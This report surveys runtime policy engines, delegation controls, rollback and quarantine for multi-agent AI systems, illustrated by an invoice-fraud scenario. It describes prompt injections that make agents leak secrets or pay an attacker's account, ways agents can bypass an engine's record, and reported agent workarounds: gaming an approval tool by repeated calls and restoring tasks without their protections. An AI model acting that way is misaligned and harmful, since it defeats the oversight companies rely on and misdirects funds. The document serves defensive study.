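The policy engine sits between the model's proposed tool call and the program that carries it out. One part intercepts each call, and another checks it against the rules. If the rules allow the call, the engine passes it to the tool. Otherwise the engine blocks it, and the agent usually receives a message explaining why. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway through which every tool call must pass, so a model can't bypass the rules by wording its output differently.

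If the company only used a prompt to tell the payment agent never to pay an unconfirmed account, such payments would become rarer, but nothing would stop the agent if it proposed one anyway. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring software company Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. He also recommends never giving the agent unrestricted credentials, because an agent that holds the bank password can make payments without going through the gateway.

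Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They told an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini not to send secrets outside the company, then had it summarise a document containing a fake notice about a compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. When a policy engine enforced the restriction instead, no plans leaked in any trial, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025. A current model would probably obey the prompt more often, but it could still fail sometimes, and with only a prompt in place, nothing would block the email when it did.

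### A policy that depends on the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call their approach "policies on paths". They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- ***A*** is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- ***P*** is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed.
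- ***s*\*** is the proposed action and its input. Its result doesn't exist yet.
- **Σ** is the organisation's state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't. It doesn't use the path, the action's input or the organisation's state. On Wednesday it returns 0 for the payment, whatever the account number, because the payment agent is permitted to make payments. A more useful policy could use Σ, which might record that the supplier's account changed on Monday and that nobody has phoned the supplier since.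 Prompts are not a case of the function, because they change what an agent is likely to propose but don't evaluate what it proposes.

The engine combines the outputs of all its policies into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

It allows the action, pauses it (to ask a person, for example) or blocks it, depending on *v*. The formula gives the chance of at least one policy violation only if the violations are independent. Three policies that each return 0.3 because of the same new account number would give a score of 0.66, although they all reflect one concern. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would block.

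The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which is developing such a policy engine. The engine currently treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody has enough labelled runs to turn them into probabilities. Even without probabilities, the list of inputs is useful because it shows what data an engine must collect.

### Seven checks

For several agents working together, the engine has at least seven things to check:

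| Check | Data it needs | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting, and for whom? | A verified identity for each agent and for the person or team behind it | An agent acts under another's name, or someone has altered it |
| Does authority narrow at each delegation? | The rights each agent received, and from whom | An agent gets another to do what it may not do itself |
| Where did the inputs come from? | A link from each value to its source | A value from a stranger's email decides a sensitive action |
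| Is this memory write trusted? | The old value, the new value, its source and any approval | A claim in an email becomes company data |
| Is this sequence of actions allowed? | The order of earlier steps | An agent pays before anyone has confirmed the account |
| Do several agents' actions together break a rule? | A state that all agents' actions update | Two permitted actions add up to a forbidden one |
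| Is the engine's own record complete? | Every route by which agents can act, and proof that the engine covers it | A missing event makes a bad action look harmless |

### Identity and delegated authority

To check identity, Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of each agent's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the agent's prompt or tools. The engine recomputes the hash at the start of every task. This would detect a change to the payment agent's instructions, but it would find nothing in the invoice case, where all three agents are intact.

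An agent's right to contact another agent should also be separate from its right to have that agent carry out a request. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a system called SAGA makes this distinction. The intake agent needs to send messages to the records agent, but that alone shouldn't allow it to have a supplier's bank details changed.

The usual rule for delegation is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has:

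rights(delegated task) ⊆ rights(delegating agent)

*DelegateGuard* (2026) enforces limits on delegated permissions with a table of grants that the agents cannot edit. Its monitor creates a grant for a delegated task only if the parent grant is still active and covers everything the new grant allows. Withdrawing a grant also invalidates every grant derived from it.

This check could have stopped the fraud on Monday. The records agent normally uses its own right to update supplier records, whoever sends the request. Under the delegation rule, a request from the intake agent would carry only the intake agent's rights, which cover reading attachments and passing on their contents. The records agent could then not overwrite the account number at step 5. It also could not correct a supplier's postal address at the intake agent's request, so the company would have to give the intake agent the right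 to request only some changes.

The protection works only if the initial permissions are narrow enough. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that let a language model choose the permissions for a task, then use cryptography to prevent later agents from expanding them. If the model initially grants permission to change bank details, every later delegation can be valid and still allow the fraud.

A valid grant can also become unsafe while agents are using it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) uses the reported condition of agents earlier in the chain, so the engine can refuse requests that descend from a compromised agent without blocking unrelated work, but something else has to detect the compromise. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) checks at each new tool call whether the original authorisation still covers a task that has grown.

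### Memory, sequences and combined actions

Some engines check only calls to outside tools and treat memory as internal. DelegateGuard sends memory writes and messages between agents through the same monitor as tool calls. The company could therefore hold any write that replaces an account number with one from an attachment, which would catch the change on Monday.

A rule about memory writes must separate information from authority. Zhou and Zhang point out that a document can be a source of facts for a task without being a valid source of approval for an action. An agent may therefore take the amount from the PDF, but not the instruction on where to send the money.

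Giving agents separate memories would be another solution. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that talks to several people through different chat services but stores everything in one memory. A health problem that its owner mentions privately could come up when his manager asks about a meeting. They split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and checked every exchange between them. When the manager's agent asked whether the owner was free, the private agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments. The engine blocked that answer, and the second gave only the times. A language model judged whether the answer contained private reasons, so a cleverly worded answer might get through. The invoice agents can't separate their memories this way, because sharing supplier records is part of their job.

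To enforce rules about sequences, the engine needs a record of events in order. Palumbo and colleagues gave a coding agent a rule that required security scans after every edit before it could publish code, so a scan from before the edit would not count. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a database query that was open to SQL injection and tried to publish it. The engine blocked the attempt, a scan found the flaw, and the agent fixed it and published the corrected code. Phone confirmations should work the same way, since a call about a supplier's old account doesn't verify the new one.

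Some violations appear only when the engine combines records from several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and later delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent may do only its own task, but together they can pass information about the deal to the trading side. The engine can detect this only if its shared state records what the advisory agent read.

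The invoice company might have a rule that no agent may both change a supplier's account and pay it. The fraud doesn't break that rule, because one agent changes the account and another pays it. A rule against paying a recently changed account without a phone call would work better, but to enforce it, the governance layer needs access to both the records agent's write and the payment agent's proposal.

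### One recursive rule for the invoice

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a policy engine that brings these records together. It stores every message, tool call and result from every agent as an event in a graph. A link shows that a later event may depend on an earlier one. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the links back and applies the company's rules to every event it finds.

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. The rule `A :- B, C.` means that A holds if B and C both hold. A rule can be recursive, meaning it refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. Datalog always reaches an answer when the set of facts is finite, so an agent never waits forever for a decision. If the rules both permit and deny an action, the denial takes precedence.

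This policy, in FORGE's style, would stop the invoice payment:

```
FromEmail(e, n) :- EmailContent(e), Mentions(e, n).
FromEmail(e, n) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromEmail(d, n).
Deny(a)         :- Pays(a, n), FromEmail(a, n), not PhoneConfirmed(n).
```

The first line marks any email or attachment that mentions an account number *n*. The second line is recursive and passes the mark to every event that depends on a marked one. The last line blocks a payment to *n* if the payment has the mark and nobody has confirmed *n* by phone. With *N* as the attacker's account number, the engine would reason as follows:

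| Step | Event | Depends on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Intake agent reads the PDF | – | FromEmail(2, *N*) |
| 3 | Intake agent passes on *N* | Step 2 | FromEmail(3, *N*) |
| 5 | Records agent stores *N* | Step 3 | FromEmail(5, *N*) |
| 7 | Payment agent reads the record | Step 5 | FromEmail(7, *N*) |
| 8 | Payment agent proposes to pay *N* | Step 7 | FromEmail(8, *N*), so Deny(8) |

The policy tracks only account numbers, so it doesn't block every invoice just because the amount also comes from the email. It also doesn't require a phone call for an account number that never appeared in an email, unlike the temporal formula for unconfirmed accounts. But many invoices print the supplier's account number, so the company would have to enter its existing confirmations before turning the policy on. Otherwise, the policy would block payments to suppliers the company has paid for years.

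The link between steps 5 and 7 is the weak point. FORGE's standard setup links a tool's result to the call that requested it, so Wednesday's database result would depend on Wednesday's lookup. The company itself would have to link that result to Monday's write. Without that link, the mark never reaches the payment and the money goes to the attacker.

### When the engine's record has gaps

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces a policy holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it uses are accurate. An agent that can write and run code might open its own network connection, which FORGE would not detect unless someone had connected that route to it. A tool that starts several tasks at once can also send messages before FORGE has recorded them.

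Bounded Agents denies an action when the engine can't reach the store that holds its records. This is sensible when the engine can detect the failure, but it doesn't help with a connection nobody knew existed, because the engine has no sign that anything is missing. The company would have to look for such connections in advance, for example by listing every program that can write to the supplier database.

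### What FORGE achieved in tests

Palumbo and colleagues ran the AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o. In the four configurations below, the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence:

| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Mean seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 |
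| List of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 |
| FORGE with Fides rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 |

The Fides rules block any consequential action once the agent has untrusted content in its context. FORGE's own provenance rules instead check whether the user asked for that kind of action and where its target came from, so an agent can read a stranger's email and still send a message to an address the user supplied. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under FORGE's rules as under the Fides rules, at a similar level of security.

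With the provenance rules, the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did with no added defence, even when there was no attack. Having a language model choose a list of allowed tools for each request let the agent complete more tasks, but more attacks succeeded. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the list for low-risk tasks and keep the provenance rules for payments.

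In a customer-service test with 32 agents running at once, half of FORGE's decisions took less than a millisecond. Most of the added time seems to come from agents retrying after a refusal. Retries can also improve results, because agents learn from the refusal what they did wrong. Across three models, FORGE raised the success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% and on retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%, though Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

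The one test that measured several agents working together used five agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce a rule that agents needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it, and their conclusions were correct in every run. FORGE raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. But the test contained no attacker, and the agents obtained approval by calling a tool repeatedly until it granted approval. The test shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps across agents, but doesn't measure how well it stops poison that spreads between them.

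### Simpler rule languages

Other engines use simpler rules. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, as in "before a payment, if the account is new, ask a person". Progent sets conditions on the names and arguments of tool calls. It can tighten its policy automatically but needs approval to loosen it, according to *Agent libOS* (2026). ShieldAgent extracts rules from an organisation's policy documents, and GuardAgent has a language model write code to check each action.

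In Palumbo and colleagues' own comparison, none of these four supports recursive rules or follows dependencies from one agent to another. A developer could probably still stop the invoice payment with AgentSpec by writing a condition that checks when the supplier's account last changed. That works for routes someone has anticipated, but a recursive rule also covers a number that passes through a fourth agent or a spreadsheet, provided the engine records the links.

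### Duties and exceptions

FORGE's rules decide whether an action may go ahead. Company policies often also say what must happen afterwards. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use deontic logic, the logic of what is allowed and required, to express both. Their system, AgenticRei, has four kinds of rule, which the invoice company could use like this:

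- **Permission:** the records agent may change a supplier's account number.
- **Prohibition:** the payment agent may not pay an account that nobody has confirmed.
- **Obligation:** after changing an account number, the records agent must ask a clerk to phone the supplier within a day.
- **Dispensation:** the records agent need not request the call if the supplier confirmed the change in person.

A prohibition alone would block the payment on Wednesday, and someone would then have to find out why. The obligation requires a clerk to call on Monday or Tuesday, so a genuine change of bank need not delay the payment. Joshi and colleagues point out that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages that companies already use, have no built-in way to express such an obligation. AgenticRei also lets the policy author state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, so the outcome doesn't depend on their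 order in a file.

AgenticRei reliably creates the duty but can't make an agent fulfil it, so it tracks the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. It is a prototype that simulates credential checks and doesn't protect its log from tampering. Its decisions took under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements, but Joshi and colleagues haven't tested it on attacks or measured how much legitimate work it blocks.

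Their main example shows how hard such policies are to write. A payments agent may make a high-value payment only with a treasury officer's approval, and an approved payment must be reported to the US authorities. As printed, the policy denies anything it doesn't explicitly permit, and it doesn't permit ordinary small payments, so it would block them unless another policy allowed them.

### Rules that nobody wrote

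An engine enforces only the rules it has, so an attacker doesn't need to defeat it when no rule forbids the attack. In one AgentDojo attack, the user asked for the best-rated hotel within a price limit, and planted text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. FORGE's provenance rules checked that the hotel came from a trusted catalogue but didn't check its price or rating, so they allowed the booking. This happened in only 3 of 4,745 attacked runs. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that goals such as using tools safely depend too much on context to be specified completely.

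Language models can help write rules, but their mistakes are easy to miss. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. They revised each version until it agreed with a model judge on every recorded decision. On new tasks, the five versions succeeded in 67% to 100% of runs, compared with 100% for a human-written policy. The main error was requiring an accepted reason for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only for claims based on travel insurance. The recorded decisions included no cancellation that the policy should have allowed, so even a rule against all cancellations would have passed. The invoice company should therefore test its rules on genuine changes of bank as well as on frauds. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy without enforcement at first to see what it would have blocked.

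A harmful action can satisfy a correct rule. Suppose the false notice in the PDF also gives a new phone number for the supplier. A clerk calls it, the attacker confirms the change, and the clerk records a phone confirmation, so the rule allows the payment. To prevent this, the rule must require a call to a number the company had before the email arrived, and the record must show which number the clerk called.

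Like MELON, FORGE did not check the text of final answers in this test, so it missed attacks that needed only a text reply. Ten attacks still had an effect under its provenance rules when the program repeated the user's request, and all ten resulted in a recommendation of the attacker's hotel.

### A shared state that is out of date

To apply rules about several agents, the engine needs an up-to-date state. Suppose the records agent changes an account number and the payment agent pays that account a second later. If the engine hasn't processed the change yet, it checks the payment against the old record. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's shared state updates with a delay and may miss violations when many agents act at once. FORGE instead waits until it has processed every recorded event that the action depends on. This keeps it from missing those events, but agents may have to wait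 when the system is busy.

The engine can also fail altogether. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the system should then block everything wherever the law requires guarantees. Under that rule, the invoice company could not pay suppliers until the engine was running again, so it would need a backup engine and probably a way for staff to make urgent payments by hand.

### Too many requests for approval

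When the rules can't settle a case, the engine can refer it to a person. At 100 payments a day and ten minutes each, reviewing every payment would take almost 17 hours a day, more than two people's full-time work. If the engine referred only payments involving recently changed accounts, and these made up 2% of the total, the reviews would take 20 minutes a day.

Assaraf says that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends letting agents read data freely within an approved scope, checking reversible changes more closely, and requiring human approval only for actions that are irreversible or affect many people. The payment would need human approval. Changing a supplier's account number can seem reversible because somebody can restore the old number, so a company following this advice might let the records agent do it without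 approval.

Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer with too much material and too little time may approve almost anything. They argue this from experience and logic, without measurements, but the invoice example shows how it could happen. A clerk asked on Wednesday to pay an approved invoice to the account on file would have no reason to refuse. A useful request would include the old and new account numbers, the PDF that supplied the new one, and a note that nobody has phoned the supplier.

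An approval should also cover only the action the clerk examined. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system in which the user approves an exact description of an operation and a separate program with the credentials carries out only that operation. *AGATE* (2026) treats authority as something an action uses up. With both, the clerk could approve one payment to one account, and the payment agent would need a new approval to pay that account again.

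## What can be undone once an alarm is raised?

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. If the company shut down all three agents on Wednesday evening and cleared their message histories, the supplier's record would still contain the false account number and the attacker would still have the money. Another agent or a clerk might also have copied the number elsewhere by then.

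### What a rollback can restore

A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, or checkpoint. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, sort departures from a task by what a rollback would achieve:

- **Transient read drift:** the agent has only read things, and the cause was a one-off mistake. Resetting its message history is enough.
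- **Persistent read drift:** the agent has only read things, but the poisoned text is still there. The agent will read it again after the reset, so it also needs a warning.
- **Write drift:** the agent has changed something outside itself. Somebody has to repair each change as well as reset the agent.

They define a write as irreversible if the agent has no operation that restores the previous state using the information it has at that moment. Monday's change to the supplier's record is reversible only if the agent still has the old account number. Wednesday's payment is irreversible because the company can ask its bank to recall the money but can't force its return.

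Engineers use compensating actions for effects that a rollback can't undo. *POLAR* (2026) traces current versions to the Saga pattern of 1987, in which a system that fails partway runs a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. Compensation doesn't always restore the original situation. For example, a second email can correct the first, but the recipient has already read it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems for agents and finds that, with all of them, someone must still reconcile effects already released to outside services. Even rollback is uncommon, and only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any mechanism for it.

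An action is easier to cancel before it leaves the company. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a temporary copy and holds emails, payments and other external actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. The system stopped the violations in all 45 risky workflows tested, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped them in 14. But it checks each task separately, so Monday's update could become permanent two days before the payment agent starts its own task. The outbox would still help if the company released payments only in the evening, because an alarm on Wednesday afternoon could then cancel the transfer.

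### The invoice with an early and a late alarm

Suppose a monitor flags the changed account number either on Tuesday, the day before the payment, or on Saturday, three days after it. In both cases, a clerk first calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had and learns that the new account is not the supplier's. *N* is again the attacker's account number.

| Step | Alarm on Tuesday | Alarm on Saturday |
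|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause | Hold payments to this supplier | Hold payments to this supplier and all payments to *N* |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Suspend the records agent's right to change bank details | Do the same, and cancel any standing approval to pay *N* |
| 3. Find the injection point | Follow the record's history back to the PDF | Follow the payment back to the record, then to the PDF |
| 4. Trace what came from it | Find the supplier's record and any copies of it | Also find the payment, the invoice marked as paid and any notice of payment sent to the supplier |
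| 5. Reverse what is reversible | Restore the old account number | Also mark the invoice as unpaid, correct the notice and ask the bank to recall the money |
| 6. Clean the memory | Remove *N* from shared memory and summaries | Also remove notes that treat the payment as successful |
| 7. Restart | Let the payment agent pay the old account on Wednesday | Have a person approve a second payment before the agents resume |

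On Tuesday the company can undo everything, and the supplier may never notice. By Saturday it can still repair its own records but may have to pay twice. It also has to reverse step 9, in which the payment agent marked the invoice as paid. That step was benign on its own, but if the company reversed only the hijacked steps, its system would still show the invoice as paid and the supplier would get nothing.

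### Walking back through the run

El Hamraoui and colleagues automated part of this work with a small language model that a company can add to an existing agent. A separate detector supplies the step where it suspects the agent went wrong. The model examines that step and then earlier ones, in five roles:

1. It decides whether the step fits the task.
2. If it doesn't, the model lists the changes the step made and any irrelevant reads.
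3. If there were changes, it names the applications involved, so that a program can fetch their documentation.
4. It uses the documentation to sort the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. After a set number of consecutive steps that fit the task, it decides whether to reset the agent's message history or give the case to a person with a report.

The current version gives a person every case in which the agent changed something, even if the change is reversible. El Hamraoui and colleagues therefore tested full recovery only on read drift. They used 40 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated email, payment and other applications, and inserted an instruction that sent the agent to a different task:

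| | One-off instruction, GPT-4o agent | Persistent instruction, GPT-4o agent | Persistent instruction, GPT-4o-mini agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 35.3% | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| Attack, no recovery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recovery by the small trained model | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Recovery by the agent's own model | 32.5% | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed. Recovery restored much of the lost performance for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning after the reset. The differences between recovery models are uncertain because GPT-4o's score varied by about seven points between the two tests even without an attack.

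The invoice run would cause problems even if someone joined the three agents' logs. If the detector flagged the payment at step 8, the model would check steps 7 and 6 and find that both fit the task. If two such steps were enough to end the search, it would stop just before the false update at step 5. If the detector flagged step 5 instead, the model would only move to earlier steps and would never examine the payment. Either way, a person would receive the case with an incomplete report.

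Restoring a full checkpoint can be fast once the injection point is known. In all ten trials of *ElephantAgent* (2026), an auditing model identified the right step and the system restored the last clean checkpoint. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds. But if the invoice company waited until Saturday to restore its whole supplier database to its state before Monday's email, it would also lose the week's genuine updates.

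### Finding and removing every copy

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indices, cached plans and shared files among the places a rollback should cover, and notes that a rollback can repair only the copies someone has found. In the invoice case, a clerk might have exported the supplier's details to a spreadsheet on Tuesday. If the company cleaned the database but missed the spreadsheet, someone could still use it to pay *N* next month.

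Rebuilding the agent's context from approved material reduces the need to find everything derived from a suspect message. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) does this after marking everything that the system's records trace to the message. A copy missing from those records stays out of the new context because nobody approved it.

Agents do not reliably clean their own memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 poisoning cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In its opening example, which is close to the invoice case, an agent stores a payment instruction from a supplier's PDF as a lasting preference. In 56.1% of the cases where the poison had entered memory, the agents removed or neutralised it and kept all the required good memories. The clean-up request didn't identify the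 false entry, so a company that already knows the false account number might do better.

Scanning memories for suspicious text also works poorly when the poison is a plausible false fact. *memorywire* (2026) scores clean-up methods by combining the removal of poison (*ER*), the retention of useful entries (*UR*) and resistance to the poison coming back (*RR*):

score = harmonic mean(*ER*, *UR*) × *RR*

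Doing nothing and deleting the whole memory both score zero. Text scanners scored 0.036. The most effective method used each entry's recorded origin, so a company that saved the source of the account number on Monday has an advantage.

Marking an entry in shared memory as false helps only if something enforces the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an agent acted unsafely on a revoked fact from shared memory in 354 of 810 runs. When the system filtered out revoked entries before the agent read them, the number fell to zero.

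### Running the task again

A restarted agent may repeat an action because the action is missing from its restored history. *ACRFence* (2026) keeps a separate log of irreversible calls. If the agent proposes the same payment again, ACRFence returns the recorded result instead of paying again. If the recipient or amount differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. On Saturday, it would therefore also block the correct payment to the supplier's old account, giving a person a chance to approve it.

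The restart must also preserve the company's safeguards. According to *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), when a protective service fails, agents may get the task working again without the protection. If the phone-confirmation system were down on Saturday, for example, the payment agent should wait rather than look for another way to pay.

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make an agent's second attempt better than its first. In one banking task, an agent left out the amount when depositing a $25 cheque, so it couldn't close the account. When it tried to diagnose the failure itself, it blamed missing account information and repeated the faulty call.

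AgentTether divides a failed run into units of decision, action and result, and links units that share data or errors. Two detectors flag unusual units. One was trained on 21,143 successful runs of other tasks, and the other compares the failed run's units with one another. A language model then follows the links back to the likely cause and writes advice for the next attempt. AgentTether also records which problems earlier attempts fixed, so later attempts don't reintroduce them.

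Agents become less likely to follow advice given only at the start of a re-run as the re-run goes on. They were still following it in 71% of re-runs by the fifth tool call, and in fewer than half by the thirteenth. AgentTether therefore checks the agent during the re-run and adds reminders when the agent repeats itself or departs from the advice.

The tests used τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks, with Qwen3.7-max as the agent and up to three re-runs per failed task:

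| Method | Repaired, all areas (123 failed runs) | Repaired, banking (83 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without advice | 53 | 22 |
| Agent's own reflection | 55 | 22 |
| AgentTether, advice only | 74 | 39 |
| AgentTether, advice and reminders | 85 | 49 |

The reminders repaired 16 runs that advice alone did not, but five other runs succeeded only without them. Three of those five were banking runs, in which AgentTether intervened about 29 times on average, compared with 11 in the banking runs that the reminders repaired. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a required action can make the agent replan instead of taking the action.

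These were ordinary mistakes by single agents, and the benchmark reported which runs had failed, whereas the invoice payment would have looked like a success. AgentTether also improves the next attempt without undoing the previous one's actions, so it would not recover the money.

### Replacing an agent with a clean copy

When DynaTrust replaces an agent that is no longer trusted, it gives the copy the same role and connections but not the original's private memory. In the 100-turn case study by Li, Hu and colleagues, DynaTrust replaced a programming agent at turn 69. The copy had a trust score of about 0.95 over the next three turns and blocked a new attack at turn 89.

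One case study with one replacement is little evidence of how reliably replacing an agent works. It also would not help in the invoice case, because the records agent is sound and the false number is in shared memory. A clean copy of the payment agent would read the same supplier record and pay *N*.

### How much to stop

The disruption from a false alarm depends on how many agents it stops. The company with 100,000 runs a day gets roughly 1,000 false alarms daily. If each one halted every agent for a ten-minute review, the agents would hardly ever run. Pausing only the flagged run each time would delay about 1% of runs.

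In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares shutting down the whole system to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. His company sells software that isolates and restarts single agents, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. Isolating one agent is not enough if other agents have already used its output. In a survey by WanAware, a monitoring vendor, only 26% of IT leaders thought they could measure a rogue agent's impact within minutes.

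Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured the difference between stopping one agent, stopping everything and restricting only what the false data had reached. Airlock records which agents read which outputs and traces them forward after an alarm. It can then quarantine every affected agent or make a selective cut. For the cut, it looks for the set *C* of restrictions that stops the least healthy work:

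minimise Σ *c*(*a*) over the restrictions *a* in *C*, so that no path remains from the false data to a protected action

Here *c*(*a*) estimates how much healthy work the restriction *a* would stop. Airlock counts a restriction only if it is expected to take effect before the harmful action does.

On Tuesday, the company could pause the payment agent, which would delay about 100 payments a day. Blocking payments to the one supplier would break the same path and delay only that supplier's invoices, so a company using the selective cut would do that instead.

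Zhan and colleagues compared the responses in 42 runs with false data:

| Response | Runs with no further harm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine affected agents | 42 | 83% |
| Selective cut | 42 | 100% |

In a smart-home test with language-model agents, quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the day's schedule. A selective cut, which blocked only the assistant's protected actions, left it able to answer five of six questions correctly.

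But in these tests Airlock was told exactly which output was false, so the results don't measure the effects of wrong alarms. Airlock also doesn't repair memory. In another test, an assistant that already had a false schedule in its memory gave no correct answers under either response. Airlock's records also have to be up to date. With 63 sites, they arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.

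A partial restriction is therefore better when the company has a current record of which agents used the false data and can block every route to the harmful action. A full stop is safer when agents have credentials or connections that nobody has accounted for, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If the company lacks only a record of how far the number has spread, it could hold all payments while the agents continue to read and prepare invoices. In a separate set of 54 runs, Zhan and colleagues found that a blanket block on protected actions prevented further harm in every run and preserved a median of 65% of healthy work.

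## Who has to watch, and what must they record?

An investigator would probably need records from several organisations to trace the invoice fraud. The company may have bought its agents from a software vendor, which may rent its language model from a developer. The invoice passed through a mail service, and the payment through a bank. The law requires some organisations of these kinds to monitor agents and keep logs, but it may not require any of them to do so in the invoice case.

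### Who holds which part of the record

| Organisation | In the invoice case | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Runs the language model | Text sent to the model and its replies, for as long as the developer keeps them |
| Agent maker | Writes the prompts and connects the tools | The agents' instructions, and their trajectories if it hosts them |
| Deploying organisation | The invoice company | Supplier records, approvals, phone confirmations and its own rules |
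| Platform | The mail service and the bank | The email, the transfer and the logins used |

None of these records alone shows that Monday's PDF led to Wednesday's payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that audit systems usually assume one application and one transaction. When several agents are involved, an investigator has to combine logs from different organisations, whose clocks may disagree, to find out who authorised an action and on what basis.

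The EU's AI Act divides responsibility differently, giving most duties to the provider, which puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the European Commission's transparency guidelines count an organisation as a deployer if it takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. The invoice company would therefore be the deployer even if the vendor hosted all three agents and held all their logs.

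### Do the rules reach a group of agents?

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover them, but calls its views on agents preliminary.

Most of the duties to log and monitor apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety components of regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and systems for sensitive uses (Annex III). National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists employment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, but not paying invoices, so the invoice company would probably have none of these duties. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

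The outcome changes if a lender uses three similar agents to process loan applications. An intake agent reads payslips, a records agent saves the applicant's income, and a third agent scores the applicant's creditworthiness. A false income planted in a payslip is then a poisoned input to a high-risk system, even though only the third agent scores applicants.

Enzai, an AI governance company, reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) as treating an orchestrator and the agents it coordinates towards a high-risk decision as one high-risk system. Under the guidelines, a company that promotes its general-purpose agent for almost any use also cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret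 the Act authoritatively.

If the lender bought the agents from three suppliers, it might become the provider. Under Article 25, this happens when a company changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning general document-reading agents into a credit scorer. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Suppliers of models, tools and other components must also agree in writing with the new provider on the information and access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, except for suppliers of general-purpose models.

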